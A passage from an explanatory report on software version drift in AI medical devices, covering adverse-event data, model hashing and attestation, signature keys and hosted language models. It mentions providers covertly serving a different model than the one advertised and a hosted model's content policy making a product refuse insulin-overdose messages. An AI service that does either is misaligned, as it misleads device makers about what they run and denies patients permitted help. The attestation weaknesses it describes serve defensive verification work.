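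The European Union's standard form for manufacturers' incident reports does have a box for the software version, but those reports aren't public.

### Studies of AI devices in MAUDE

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k). Of the reports, 857 (91%) described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths.

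Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). A bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes had 319, mostly of misidentified organisms, and DarioHealth's blood glucose meter had 275. Neither resembles the imaging software that makes up most of the FDA's list of AI devices. The category for radiology triage software, which includes stroke tools such as ContaCT, had two reports.

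The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its table contradicts this. The four largest product categories together have 776 reports, or 82%, so four devices can't have more than that. Perhaps the researchers meant fewer than 5% of the devices. That would fit an earlier count: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports for 36 devices, 5.2% of those cleared by July 2023.

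The two totals, 943 and 489, are far apart even though the studies covered similar devices over similar periods. MAUDE doesn't mark which devices contain AI, so researchers have to match its reports to a separate list, and their totals depend on the matching method. Ren and colleagues, for example, searched by manufacturer and device name, which usually combines all versions of a product, including any from before it had AI.

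Many of the reports are also incomplete, and more so for AI devices than for devices in general:

| Field | Missing in AI reports | Missing in reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper gives 73% for the second row, but its counts of 610 missing entries in 943 reports come to 65%.)

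The first and third rows matter most for version drift. A report with no date can't show whether the event happened before or after an update, and nobody can check what the hospital had installed if its location is not given. Manufacturers sometimes can't supply the missing details. In one glucose meter report, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

The event type recorded in a report can also mislead. Both deaths involved users of the glucose meter, and in both cases the family told the company that the death was unrelated or gave no sign that the meter was involved. HeartFlow's analysis of one patient's heart scan came back negative in January 2019, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the false negative to a mistake by one of its analysts, not the software. Some of the glucose meter "malfunctions"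 were user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

Babic and colleagues summarise an earlier study of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and the way people used AI devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm. Running the correct version wouldn't have prevented a mistake like the one with the expired strips.

### Why a gradual loss of accuracy seldom leads to a report

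Suppose a stroke tool had a sensitivity of 95% when the FDA cleared it, and data drift has since lowered this to 85%. A hospital that scans 200 patients with blockages a year would see about 30 misses instead of 10. Nobody can tell which 20 patients are worse off, because the tool would have missed some patients even at 95%. The manufacturer can truthfully respond to each complaint by saying that the labelling gives a sensitivity below 100%.

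Most of these misses by the software wouldn't lead to a complaint, because a specialist also reads the scan. If she finds the blockage, the patient gets treated and there is no injury to report. If she misses it too, the failure looks like a clinician's error, since the clearance leaves the diagnosis to her. The hospital may investigate her reading without asking what the software did.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model hasn't necessarily failed, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high. MAUDE collects reports on individual cases, but this error is visible only across the group.

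Extra false alarms are easier to notice but even less likely to be reportable. In the Scottish study, the mammography tool Mia began to flag several times as many women, which in live use would have led to many unnecessary tests. Such tests are costly and distressing, but they rarely amount to a serious injury. Staff may also stop using a tool that has become unhelpful, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody has to report that.

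They conclude that the FDA's system offers no way to report drift, because a change in the patients isn't an adverse event. Afdideh and colleagues repeat this conclusion, which may be slightly too strong. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include claims in the labelling. A company that had measured a sensitivity of 85% for a tool labelled at 95% could hardly deny that the tool failed to meet a specification. If the extra misses were likely to cause serious injury, the company would arguably have to report. But it would first have to measure the fall, so MAUDE could record a loss of accuracy already found by monitoring but would be a poor way to find one.

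Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report any significant updates to the training data and any substantial changes in the conditions of use every three months. Researchers could then compare the dates of retraining with the dates of adverse events, which they mostly can't do today. The reports would help less with data drift, and Babic and colleagues accept that some changes will happen without the manufacturer's knowledge.

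### The TruDi reports

Reports about the TruDi navigation system rose after its maker added AI. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, when it had been on sale for about three years. Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026.

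The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. Most allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

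Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but didn't design or make it. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. Integra said the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury.

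Integra is right about what a single report can establish. The increase as a whole is harder to dismiss. Eight reports in about three years is fewer than three a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times the earlier rate. Chance can't explain that, but several things other than AI could:

- Surgeons may have used TruDi in many more operations. If they used it nine times as often, the risk per operation could have stayed the same. MAUDE doesn't record how often anyone uses a device.
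- Acclarent may have changed other parts of the software in the same release or later ones.
- Staff, patients or the company may have become more likely to report problems, for instance after the first lawsuit.
- The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

Most of the injury reports allege errors in locating the instruments, and it also isn't clear that the AI does that job. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. A wrongly identified structure could mislead a surgeon about an instrument's position relative to an artery, but a fault in the tracking hardware could do the same without any AI.

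An investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each reported case, and the system's logs to separate these explanations. With the logs, an engineer might rerun a case on the older software and see whether it gave the surgeon the same position. MAUDE doesn't contain any of this information. The TruDi figures are a good reason to investigate an update, but they can't show whether the update did harm. They also aren't evidence of version drift, since Reuters doesn't report that any hospital was running software other than what the company had released.

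Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound scans, mislabelled parts of the fetus. The software's owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

Another 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each. A MAUDE reader who counted 16 AI failures would be wrong by Medtronic's account, but has no independent way to check it.

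### The international codes

Reporters also describe each event with standard codes, which let people search thousands of reports without reading them. The IMDRF, the international forum of device regulators, maintains the codes, and the FDA matches each of its own codes to one of them, according to the agency's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* (2026). The codes fall into seven groups: the device problem, the component involved, the patient's symptoms, the effect on the patient's health, the type of investigation, its findings and its conclusion.

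The IMDRF revises the codes every year and published the latest revision in March 2026. Its working group received 380 requests for changes and accepted 128, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). IMDRF's release notes (2026) list 40 new terms, 28 of them for symptoms and medical conditions. The revision added no terms for device problems but modified 43 existing ones, including A11, the general code for software problems.

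The code closest to version drift is probably the FDA's number 2881, "Application Program Version or Upgrade Problem". The FDA's definition, as given in CISMeF, a French catalogue of medical terms, covers problems with installing updates that affect how a device performs or communicates. The March revision doesn't list any device-problem terms as retired, so the code should still be in use. It fits an update that fails halfway or puts the wrong file on a server, but it doesn't clearly fit a hospital that never installed an update or one that successfully installed a version the FDA hadn't authorised.

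An example in the IMDRF's guide to choosing codes (IMDRF, 2026) shows how a faulty update can disappear from the coded data. AI software for chest X-rays fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The manufacturer finds that its training data included too few older patients with other illnesses. The problem occurs only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

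The guide assigns 12 codes to this case, including "False Negative Result" for the device problem, "Computer Software" for the component, and "Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process" for the conclusion. None of these codes shows that the fault appeared after an update, or in which version. A regulator who searched the codes would find an AI tool with poor training data, but would have to read the description to learn that going back to version 2.2 might solve the problem.

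Data drift fits even less well. The guide has no example of it, and the closest codes are for AI training and validation. Someone reporting the sudden rise in Mia's callbacks could choose those codes because Kheiron hadn't tested Mia on images from the upgraded machines, but that would attribute the rise to Mia's training when another company's software had changed. The codes also can't show that a problem is systematic. IMDRF's *Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting (AER)* (2020) explains that they don't cover a problem's extent, such as whether it affects one case or many devices.

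Manufacturers can create more detailed codes for their own records, so a company could start tracking drift internally straight away. Anyone can ask the IMDRF for a shared code, but the deadline for the next revision passed on 1 September 2026, so a new request would normally wait for the revision after that.

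## How cryptographic model identity works

Recall notices and adverse-event reports do not reliably show which software a hospital was running. The usual evidence is a version number, a label that can be wrong. For a cryptographic check, the manufacturer computes a short value from each file in the approved version and publishes a signed list of those values. A hospital engineer can then repeat the calculation on the installed files and compare the results.

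### From files to a signed manifest

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so checking that two hashes match is in practice as reliable as comparing the files bit by bit.

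A hash can show that two files differ, but not by how much. If retraining changes one weight slightly, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. The same happens if an engineer saves identical weights in another file format.

The full scheme has five steps:

1. The manufacturer hashes every file that can affect the output.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, with the name and version of each component.
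3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single character of the manifest has changed.
4. It publishes the signed manifest in a public log.
5. The hospital's server hashes its own files at installation and at every start, and raises an alert if any hash differs from the manifest.

Suppose a stroke tool flags every scan that scores 0.50 or more, and somebody at the hospital lowers this threshold to 0.45. A scan that scores 0.47 now triggers an alert, which it would not have done in the approved version. The hashes might look like this (the values are invented and shortened):

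| Component | Approved version | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Preprocessing code | a904… | a904… |
| Runtime library | 51bb… | 51bb… |
| Settings, including the threshold | 2fd8… | e613… |

A check of the weights alone would pass. The manifest therefore has to cover the settings, the preprocessing and the runtime library as well.

Some settings, such as the address of the server that stores the scans, have to differ between hospitals. If the threshold is in the same file as that address, no hospital's file will match the manifest. The manufacturer needs to keep clinical settings in a separate file, or export them from the database in a fixed format and hash the export. A product with several approved settings needs several acceptable hashes for that file, ten in the case of Annalise Enterprise.

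### A log that nobody can quietly edit

A signature doesn't stop a manufacturer from signing a second, different manifest for the same release and claiming that it was the original. A public log makes this visible. Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, includes such a log (Gan and Ghodsi, *Sentry*, 2025).

These logs generally use a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the edit. A hospital also needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a manifest is included in a log with a million entries.

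A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to hospitals and another to the regulator. Independent monitors have to compare roots to catch this. The log also accepts false entries. These are public, but somebody still has to read the log to find them.

### What a machine has loaded

Matching files on a server's disk don't prove that the server is using them, since an old version can stay in memory until the service restarts. The server may also falsely report a match because of a fault or tampering.

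*Remote attestation* addresses both problems with a chip that holds its own private key. While the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a protected register in the chip:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next component)

Software can add to the chip's register but can't set it to a chosen value, so it can't erase an earlier entry. The hospital, or a checker elsewhere, sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register value. The random number shows that the chip signed the answer after receiving the request. The checker then compares the register value with the one the approved version would produce.

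The weights don't enter the register automatically. The start-up software has to hash them too, and it has to hash them again whenever it loads a new model. If it doesn't hash the new model, the register will still show the old weights until someone restarts the server.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed a similar check to let countries confirm that the model a company deploys is the one evaluators tested. The code and weights would run in a protected area of the processor during both evaluation and deployment, and each side could check that they were the same both times. A regulator comparing an approved medical device with a deployed one has much the same problem.

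Each layer answers a different question:

| Layer | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to the listed one | Who made the file, and whether the machine uses it |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed this manifest | Whether a regulator authorised the release |
| Log | The manifest was public by a certain date and hasn't changed since | Whether the manifest is correct |
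| Remote attestation | The machine loaded these components | Later changes in memory |
| Proof of inference (explained below) | A particular model computed this output from this input | Whether the input was the right scan |

None of these layers shows which version the regulator approved unless the regulator publishes the manifest's hash with its decision or adds its own signature. They also don't measure accuracy, so a deployed model can still match perfectly after severe data drift.

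### What can go wrong

The signature is trustworthy only while the private key is secure. Anyone who steals the key can sign a false manifest that every hospital will accept, and so can an employee with legitimate access to it. As an example of insider risk, Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

The main processor usually hashes the model and then copies it to a graphics processor (GPU), which does the calculations. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that an attacker could change the model after this check and before the calculations, so they propose hashing it on the GPU itself. But their design still depends on the GPU being trustworthy, and their table lists hardware attestation as a future feature that needs new Intel technology.

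Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, also hashes models on the GPU. It assumes that the user's machine is secure, so it protects a hospital from a corrupted download but not if the hospital's own server is compromised.

Remote attestation shifts trust to the chip's maker. Spoczynski and Melara list several ways to defeat it, including altered firmware that reports false measurements and attacks that extract the chip's key. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found such leaks in SGX and TDX, Intel's protected environments. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips of 2024 could resist a well-resourced state.

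These attacks matter less if the main concern is ordinary version drift. A hospital that missed an update or restored the wrong backup isn't trying to deceive anyone, and simply comparing hashes would catch both mistakes. Attestation is worth its extra complexity mainly where the person checking can't trust the machine or the people who run it.

### The cost of hashing

Hashing most imaging tools takes little time. Gan and Ghodsi found that GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, an image classifier with 15 million weights would take about a quarter of a second.

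Larger models take longer to check. According to Spoczynski and Melara, a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes on an ordinary processor, and a model of nearly a terabyte can take tens of minutes. A hospital would notice that delay at every restart, and a company that checked dozens of large models a day would need hours of computing time.

GPUs can hash a model faster because a Merkle tree lets them hash thousands of blocks at once. Sentry splits a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes. Its fastest design was generally between 11 and 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The largest gain was with SHA-3, a newer hash function. Gains with SHA-256 were smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across all the designs, because modern processors already have instructions for it. Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer, so if a manufacturer claimed to have retrained only the last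 layer, an inspector could confirm that the others were unchanged.

### Proofs of inference

Attestation shows what a machine loaded, but the checker has to trust the chip. A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* relies on mathematics instead. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each result, its server sends a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input. A hospital could check the proof without seeing the weights.

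The price is computing time. For every calculation in the model, the server has to produce evidence that it did the calculation correctly.

| Model | Time to produce a proof | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million weights | 88.3 seconds, later 2.2 seconds per image | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| Llama-2-7B, a language model | 388 seconds, plus 2.4 seconds to check | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
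| Llama-3 8B, a language model | 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one) | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| A language model with 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | *Toward Web 4.0* |

The figures come from two secondary accounts, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Because the figures describe different systems, they aren't directly comparable, but they give a sense of scale. The drop from 88.3 to 2.2 seconds suggests that proofs for small image classifiers are becoming practical. A CT examination is a much larger input. Even at 2.2 seconds a slice, proving 300 slices would take 11 minutes, which is a long delay for a stroke patient. That might be acceptable for an audit, because the software could send its alert immediately and the proof later. At 150 seconds per token, proving a 300-token written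 report would take 12.5 hours.

Researchers are trying to make proving faster in two ways. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that makes a separate proof for each layer, so that many processors can work at the same time. The checker also compares the commitment with the model's announced identity, which would connect a proof to a manifest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that proves less. It reveals the intermediate values and weights along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation. Committing to the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4, but the guarantee is weaker and the company has to disclose some of its weights.

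Most proof-of-inference systems work with whole numbers, so the company has to convert the model from its usual decimal arithmetic. The converted model may give slightly different scores, and the regulator would have to review it in that form. A proof that covers only the model can't show that the preprocessing chose the right images or that the software applied the right threshold.

### Why identical files can give different outputs

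A machine that passes every hash check may still give a slightly different score from the one in the regulator's file. Rounding makes a total depend on the order in which numbers are added, and that order varies between processors.

*Batching*, which means handling several requests together to use a GPU more efficiently, can change the order of additions even on a single processor. With one request, the GPU may split a long sum into parts to keep all its units busy, but with sixteen it has enough work and may not split the sum. The last digits of a patient's score can then depend on how many other scans arrived at the same time.

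Language models are more sensitive to rounding differences than imaging tools that produce a single score. They produce text one token at a time, so if rounding changes one token, everything after it can change too.

Suzuki (2026) measured the effect in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, using an open-weight language model, Gemma 4 31B, to judge whether FDA documents about blood glucose meters met requirements. The arithmetic problem is the same in patient care as in this document review. When eight senders submitted requests at once, the full output varied on 58 of 70 prompts, and the verdict (such as "Satisfied") varied on five.

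Suzuki then switched on batch-invariant processing, which adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 350 outputs were identical to those from requests sent one at a time, but the run took 18% longer. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, couldn't run in this mode.

When Suzuki moved the whole system from an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU to an Nvidia H100, with the same software and settings, the verdict still changed for 34 of 776 items (4.4%). Some of these changes began earlier in the process, when the system picked different passages for the model to read, but 30 were among the 650 items for which the model received exactly the same text. A second H100 machine, eleven days later, reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the cause was the type of GPU and not random variation.

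A scheduling setting had a smaller effect. Suzuki lowered the amount of text the software processes in one step. This made no difference when the system handled one item at a time, but it changed six to eight of the 776 verdicts when the system handled eight or sixteen at once.

His manifest therefore includes the GPU model, driver version and scheduling settings, along with the weights and software. Nobody outside his company has reproduced the results yet, and most of them come from tests on one model family. Still, a language model manifest that left out the hardware would be hard to defend.

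Suzuki also notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input. By that definition, a model with fixed weights may not be locked if its results depend on what else the server is doing.

To get identical outputs, the hospital also has to keep using the same type of GPU. The EU requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, and a given GPU may not be on sale that long. Suzuki recommends archiving the software and drivers, then rerunning the old cases on the new hardware and listing every result that changes. A simpler option for an imaging company would be to store the approved version's scores for a few hundred scans, rerun those scans after any hardware change, and accept differences too small to move a scan across the threshold.

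### Current tools

Companies can already buy or download most of what they need for cryptographic model identity. Sigstore handles signatures and logs, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a specification for signing AI models. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software component lists, have added fields for AI. These lists go further than US law, which doesn't mention weights.

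Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extended CycloneDX with fields for:

- the SHA-256 hash of the model
- the hash of the container, the package that holds the software and its libraries
- the batch size, the type of processor and any quantisation
- the training data and the conditions for using them
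- the hash of the output

A list like this would record several causes of numerical differences, but it has no separate field for a decision threshold. The container's hash would cover a threshold stored inside the package, but not one that a hospital keeps in an external database.

Vandendriessche and colleagues built a platform that creates and signs the component list while it trains a model. It detected unauthorised changes to the recorded files and added little computing time. Because the platform records the training directly, a user doesn't have to rely on the developer's description. However, the record stops when training ends, so it can't show what a hospital later installed. The platform is a prototype for a few types of model, and the researchers report that few organisations have adopted component lists. They attribute this to a lack of awareness, a lack of easy tools and the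 work of keeping the lists up to date.

Automatic tools may help with the last problem, but Radanliev and colleagues cite studies in which different tools produced different lists for the same software, so two honest companies could publish different manifests for the same release. Regulators would have to specify which files to include and their order and format.

Signed updates, which FDA guidance recommends, are probably the most familiar part of the scheme in medical devices. Radanliev and colleagues tried their full list on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated research environment. Their example is closer to medicine than most, but it doesn't show how the list would work in a device on sale, where the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator would all have to use it.

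### Which signature keys will last ten years

A device sold in December 2026 may still be in use in 2036, and the hospital has to be able to trust the manufacturer's signature throughout that time. Public warnings in the autumn of 2026 cast doubt on several common types of signature and encryption keys, but not on hash functions such as SHA-256.

RSA, an older signature method, depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. In September, programmers using AI agents raised the public factoring record from 829 bits to 862 and then to 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the 896-bit record, said that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the usual estimates, a 2,048-bit key is roughly four billion times as hard to break as a 1,024-bit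 key, so the records alone don't threaten it.

The warnings in December were more serious. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The details are secret. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

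Experts disagree about which keys the discovery affects. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA had told operators to look for these curves, while still allowing a larger one, P-384, and RSA for some purposes. Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one method of each kind, so a method missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure.

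This is unclear from the wording, but Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If he is right, even the larger keys are only a temporary solution.

A manufacturer can choose a key for a ten-year device without knowing who is right. In October, before these warnings, the US standards agency NIST published its final plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). A device sold now with such a key would rely for more than half of its life on a method that NIST advises against.

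| Signature key | Suitable for a device in use until 2036? |
|---|---|
| RSA, 1,024 bits | No; already within reach of well-equipped attackers |
| P-256 and Ed25519 | No; possibly broken, and deprecated after 2030 |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | No; below the NSA's minimum size, and deprecated after 2030 |
| RSA of at least 3,072 bits, and P-384 | Only as a stopgap; deprecated after 2030 |
| ML-DSA | Yes, on current evidence, if the manufacturer can replace it |
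| SLH-DSA | Yes, on current evidence, if the manufacturer can replace it |

ML-DSA is the post-quantum signature method that the NSA recommends for general use. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, an internal Anthropic model found a new attack on some lattice problems. Valsorda calls the attack completely theoretical. A panel of cryptographers agreed that it doesn't break ML-DSA but expects the attack to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*).

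SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are large, between about 8 and 50 kilobytes, but small compared with a file of model weights. A cautious manufacturer could sign each manifest with both SLH-DSA and a lattice-based method, and program the device to require both signatures, so that an attacker would have to break both methods.

No cryptographic method chosen in 2026 is certain to stay secure until 2036, so the device also needs a way to accept new keys. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the ability to change methods has become the main measure of readiness. The manufacturer has to send the new key while the old one is still safe, because once the old key is compromised, an attacker could send a false replacement. Replacing keys is difficult if the public key is in memory that can't be rewritten or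 the attestation key is built into a chip. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports an NSA warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

A manifest can remain in use after the key that signed it is no longer secure. If the log's operator signs the current root with a post-quantum key before the older signature method is broken, the hashes under that root will still show which manifests existed when it was signed. An attacker who broke the manufacturer's old key in 2033 could forge a manifest dated 2026, but couldn't insert it into the 2026 part of the log without changing the root.

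## Devices built on models that another company hosts

A device maker can hash only the files it holds. Some companies build products on a *hosted model*, which runs on another company's servers. The product sends the model a request over a network, such as the text of a patient's message, and receives an answer. The device maker never receives the model's weights, so it cannot hash them. The supplier controls the weights, and it has many other customers and its own reasons for changing them.

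### How a hosted model changes

Suppose a company sells software that reads patients' messages and records their blood glucose values. It tested the product with one version of a supplier's language model, and the FDA cleared it. The model behind the product can then change in three ways:

- **Update:** the supplier puts a new version behind the same name.
- **Rerouting:** the supplier sends some requests to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one at busy times.
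- **Retirement:** the supplier stops offering the version, so the device maker has to move to another model or withdraw the product.

The device maker may not find out when the host updates the model or reroutes requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how suppliers optimising their service sometimes covertly run a different model from the one they advertise and bill for. In a medical device, that would be version drift, even though neither the hospital nor the device maker had changed anything and the product's own version number had stayed the same.

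The supplier can also change how the product behaves without replacing the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions refusals, content policies and answer format. If the supplier tightened its content policy, the product might start refusing messages about an insulin overdose. If the answer format changed, the product might look for the glucose value in the wrong place.

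Device makers can often *pin* a version by requesting a specific release by its full name instead of a general name that leads to the newest one. Pinning protects them from planned updates until the supplier retires that release. It generally doesn't keep the hardware or the way the supplier groups requests constant, and both affected some of the verdicts in Suzuki's tests. Pinning also doesn't prove that the named release produced a particular answer.

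A contract can also require the hosting company to give notice before it changes the model. ISO 13485, the quality standard that US rules now incorporate, calls for a written agreement of this kind, where applicable, covering changes that affect whether a supplier's product meets the buyer's requirements. A large AI company may be unwilling to sign one with a small medical customer.

### Retirement

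Hosted models don't last long by the standards of medical devices. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examined 22 model retirements at three suppliers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months (range 3.9 to 40.3). The sample excludes models that are still available, so it may understate typical lifetimes.

Even so, the timetable is tight. Suppose a company chooses a model three months after its release, spends six months building and testing the product, and then waits 134 days for the FDA, the median 510(k) review time that Zapotoczny and colleagues found. By then the model is more than 13 months old. If the model lasts for the median time, the company will need a replacement about three months later.

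Google and Anthropic publish retirement dates, but the date can depend on where the customer gets the model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own services on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud set later dates for the same models. A device maker therefore needs to record the hosting service as well as the model's name. Published dates can also change. In April, Google gave 16 October 2026 for two Gemini 2.5 models, and it later listed 20 October.

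A device maker can't assume that a replacement model recommended by the hosting company will behave the same way as the original. The hosting company Groq recommended GPT-OSS 120B to users of Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models on 50 non-medical cases that each model had to approve or decline. The replacement reversed 19 of the 50 decisions (38%), and approvals fell from 23 to 6. The settings may explain some of the difference, because the newer model could write longer answers and had an extra setting for reasoning. But ordinary variation between runs was small. Where the data included three runs of the same model on the same case, only about 2 decisions in 300 differed from that model's usual answer.

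In the United States, a difference like that would probably require a new 510(k) unless an authorised change plan covered it. If the supplier gives less notice than testing and review require, the device maker may have to take the product off the market for a while.

Retirement also makes it harder to investigate old errors. The AI Act's ten-year rule for keeping technical documentation doesn't require anyone to keep the model running, so an investigator in 2030 could read the record of a mistake from 2026 but be unable to rerun the case. Ku and Siddiqui point out that retirement doesn't mean the supplier has destroyed the weights, so a customer could try to negotiate continued access. A company can also choose a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own servers. It can then hash and archive the files, and nobody else can retire the model.

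### Which authorised devices use a language model

On 25 June 2026, the California company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. The product helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Patients can speak or type to an "UpDoc Agent" to report glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms, and the software tells them how much insulin to take.

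The law firm McGuireWoods connects this announcement to clearance K253281 of 23 December 2025. The consultancy Innolitics was less certain in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), because companies often announce a clearance before it appears in the FDA's database and the announcement might have referred to a newer one. By August, Innolitics was citing K253281 as an example of a cleared language-model function.

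UpDoc's 510(k) summary, which the FDA published with its clearance letter, never mentions a language model. It describes a cloud application with a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", but names no model, supplier or version. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't name a model either. A count of devices that use language models would leave UpDoc out if it were based only on these documents, and could easily be zero. Including UpDoc requires accepting the company's own description. UpDoc knows what its product contains, so the product probably does use language models.

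The software computes the dose from rules and limits that a clinician has chosen, and the models don't appear to set it. Any later change under UpDoc's change plan must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Errors in the conversation can still cause harm. If a patient reports a glucose level of 115 and the model records 150, correct dosing rules will treat a normal reading as high and may raise the dose. By default, the software limits each adjustment to 20%.

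The FDA's documents don't show whether another company hosts UpDoc's models. According to 2024 press reports summarised by Innolitics, UpDoc used GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud and MedLM through Google's, but it may have changed suppliers since. UpDoc's change plan covers new default settings, insulin products, dosing features, screen designs and ways of entering data, but not replacing a language model. If a supplier retired a model, UpDoc would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether the replacement needed a new 510(k) or only a letter to file.

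Outsiders would have trouble judging the replacement model because UpDoc did no clinical testing for the clearance and neither document gives an accuracy figure for the conversational agent. The decision summary identifies the product as "UpDoc (01-00-US)", a label that could stay the same even if a supplier changed the underlying model.

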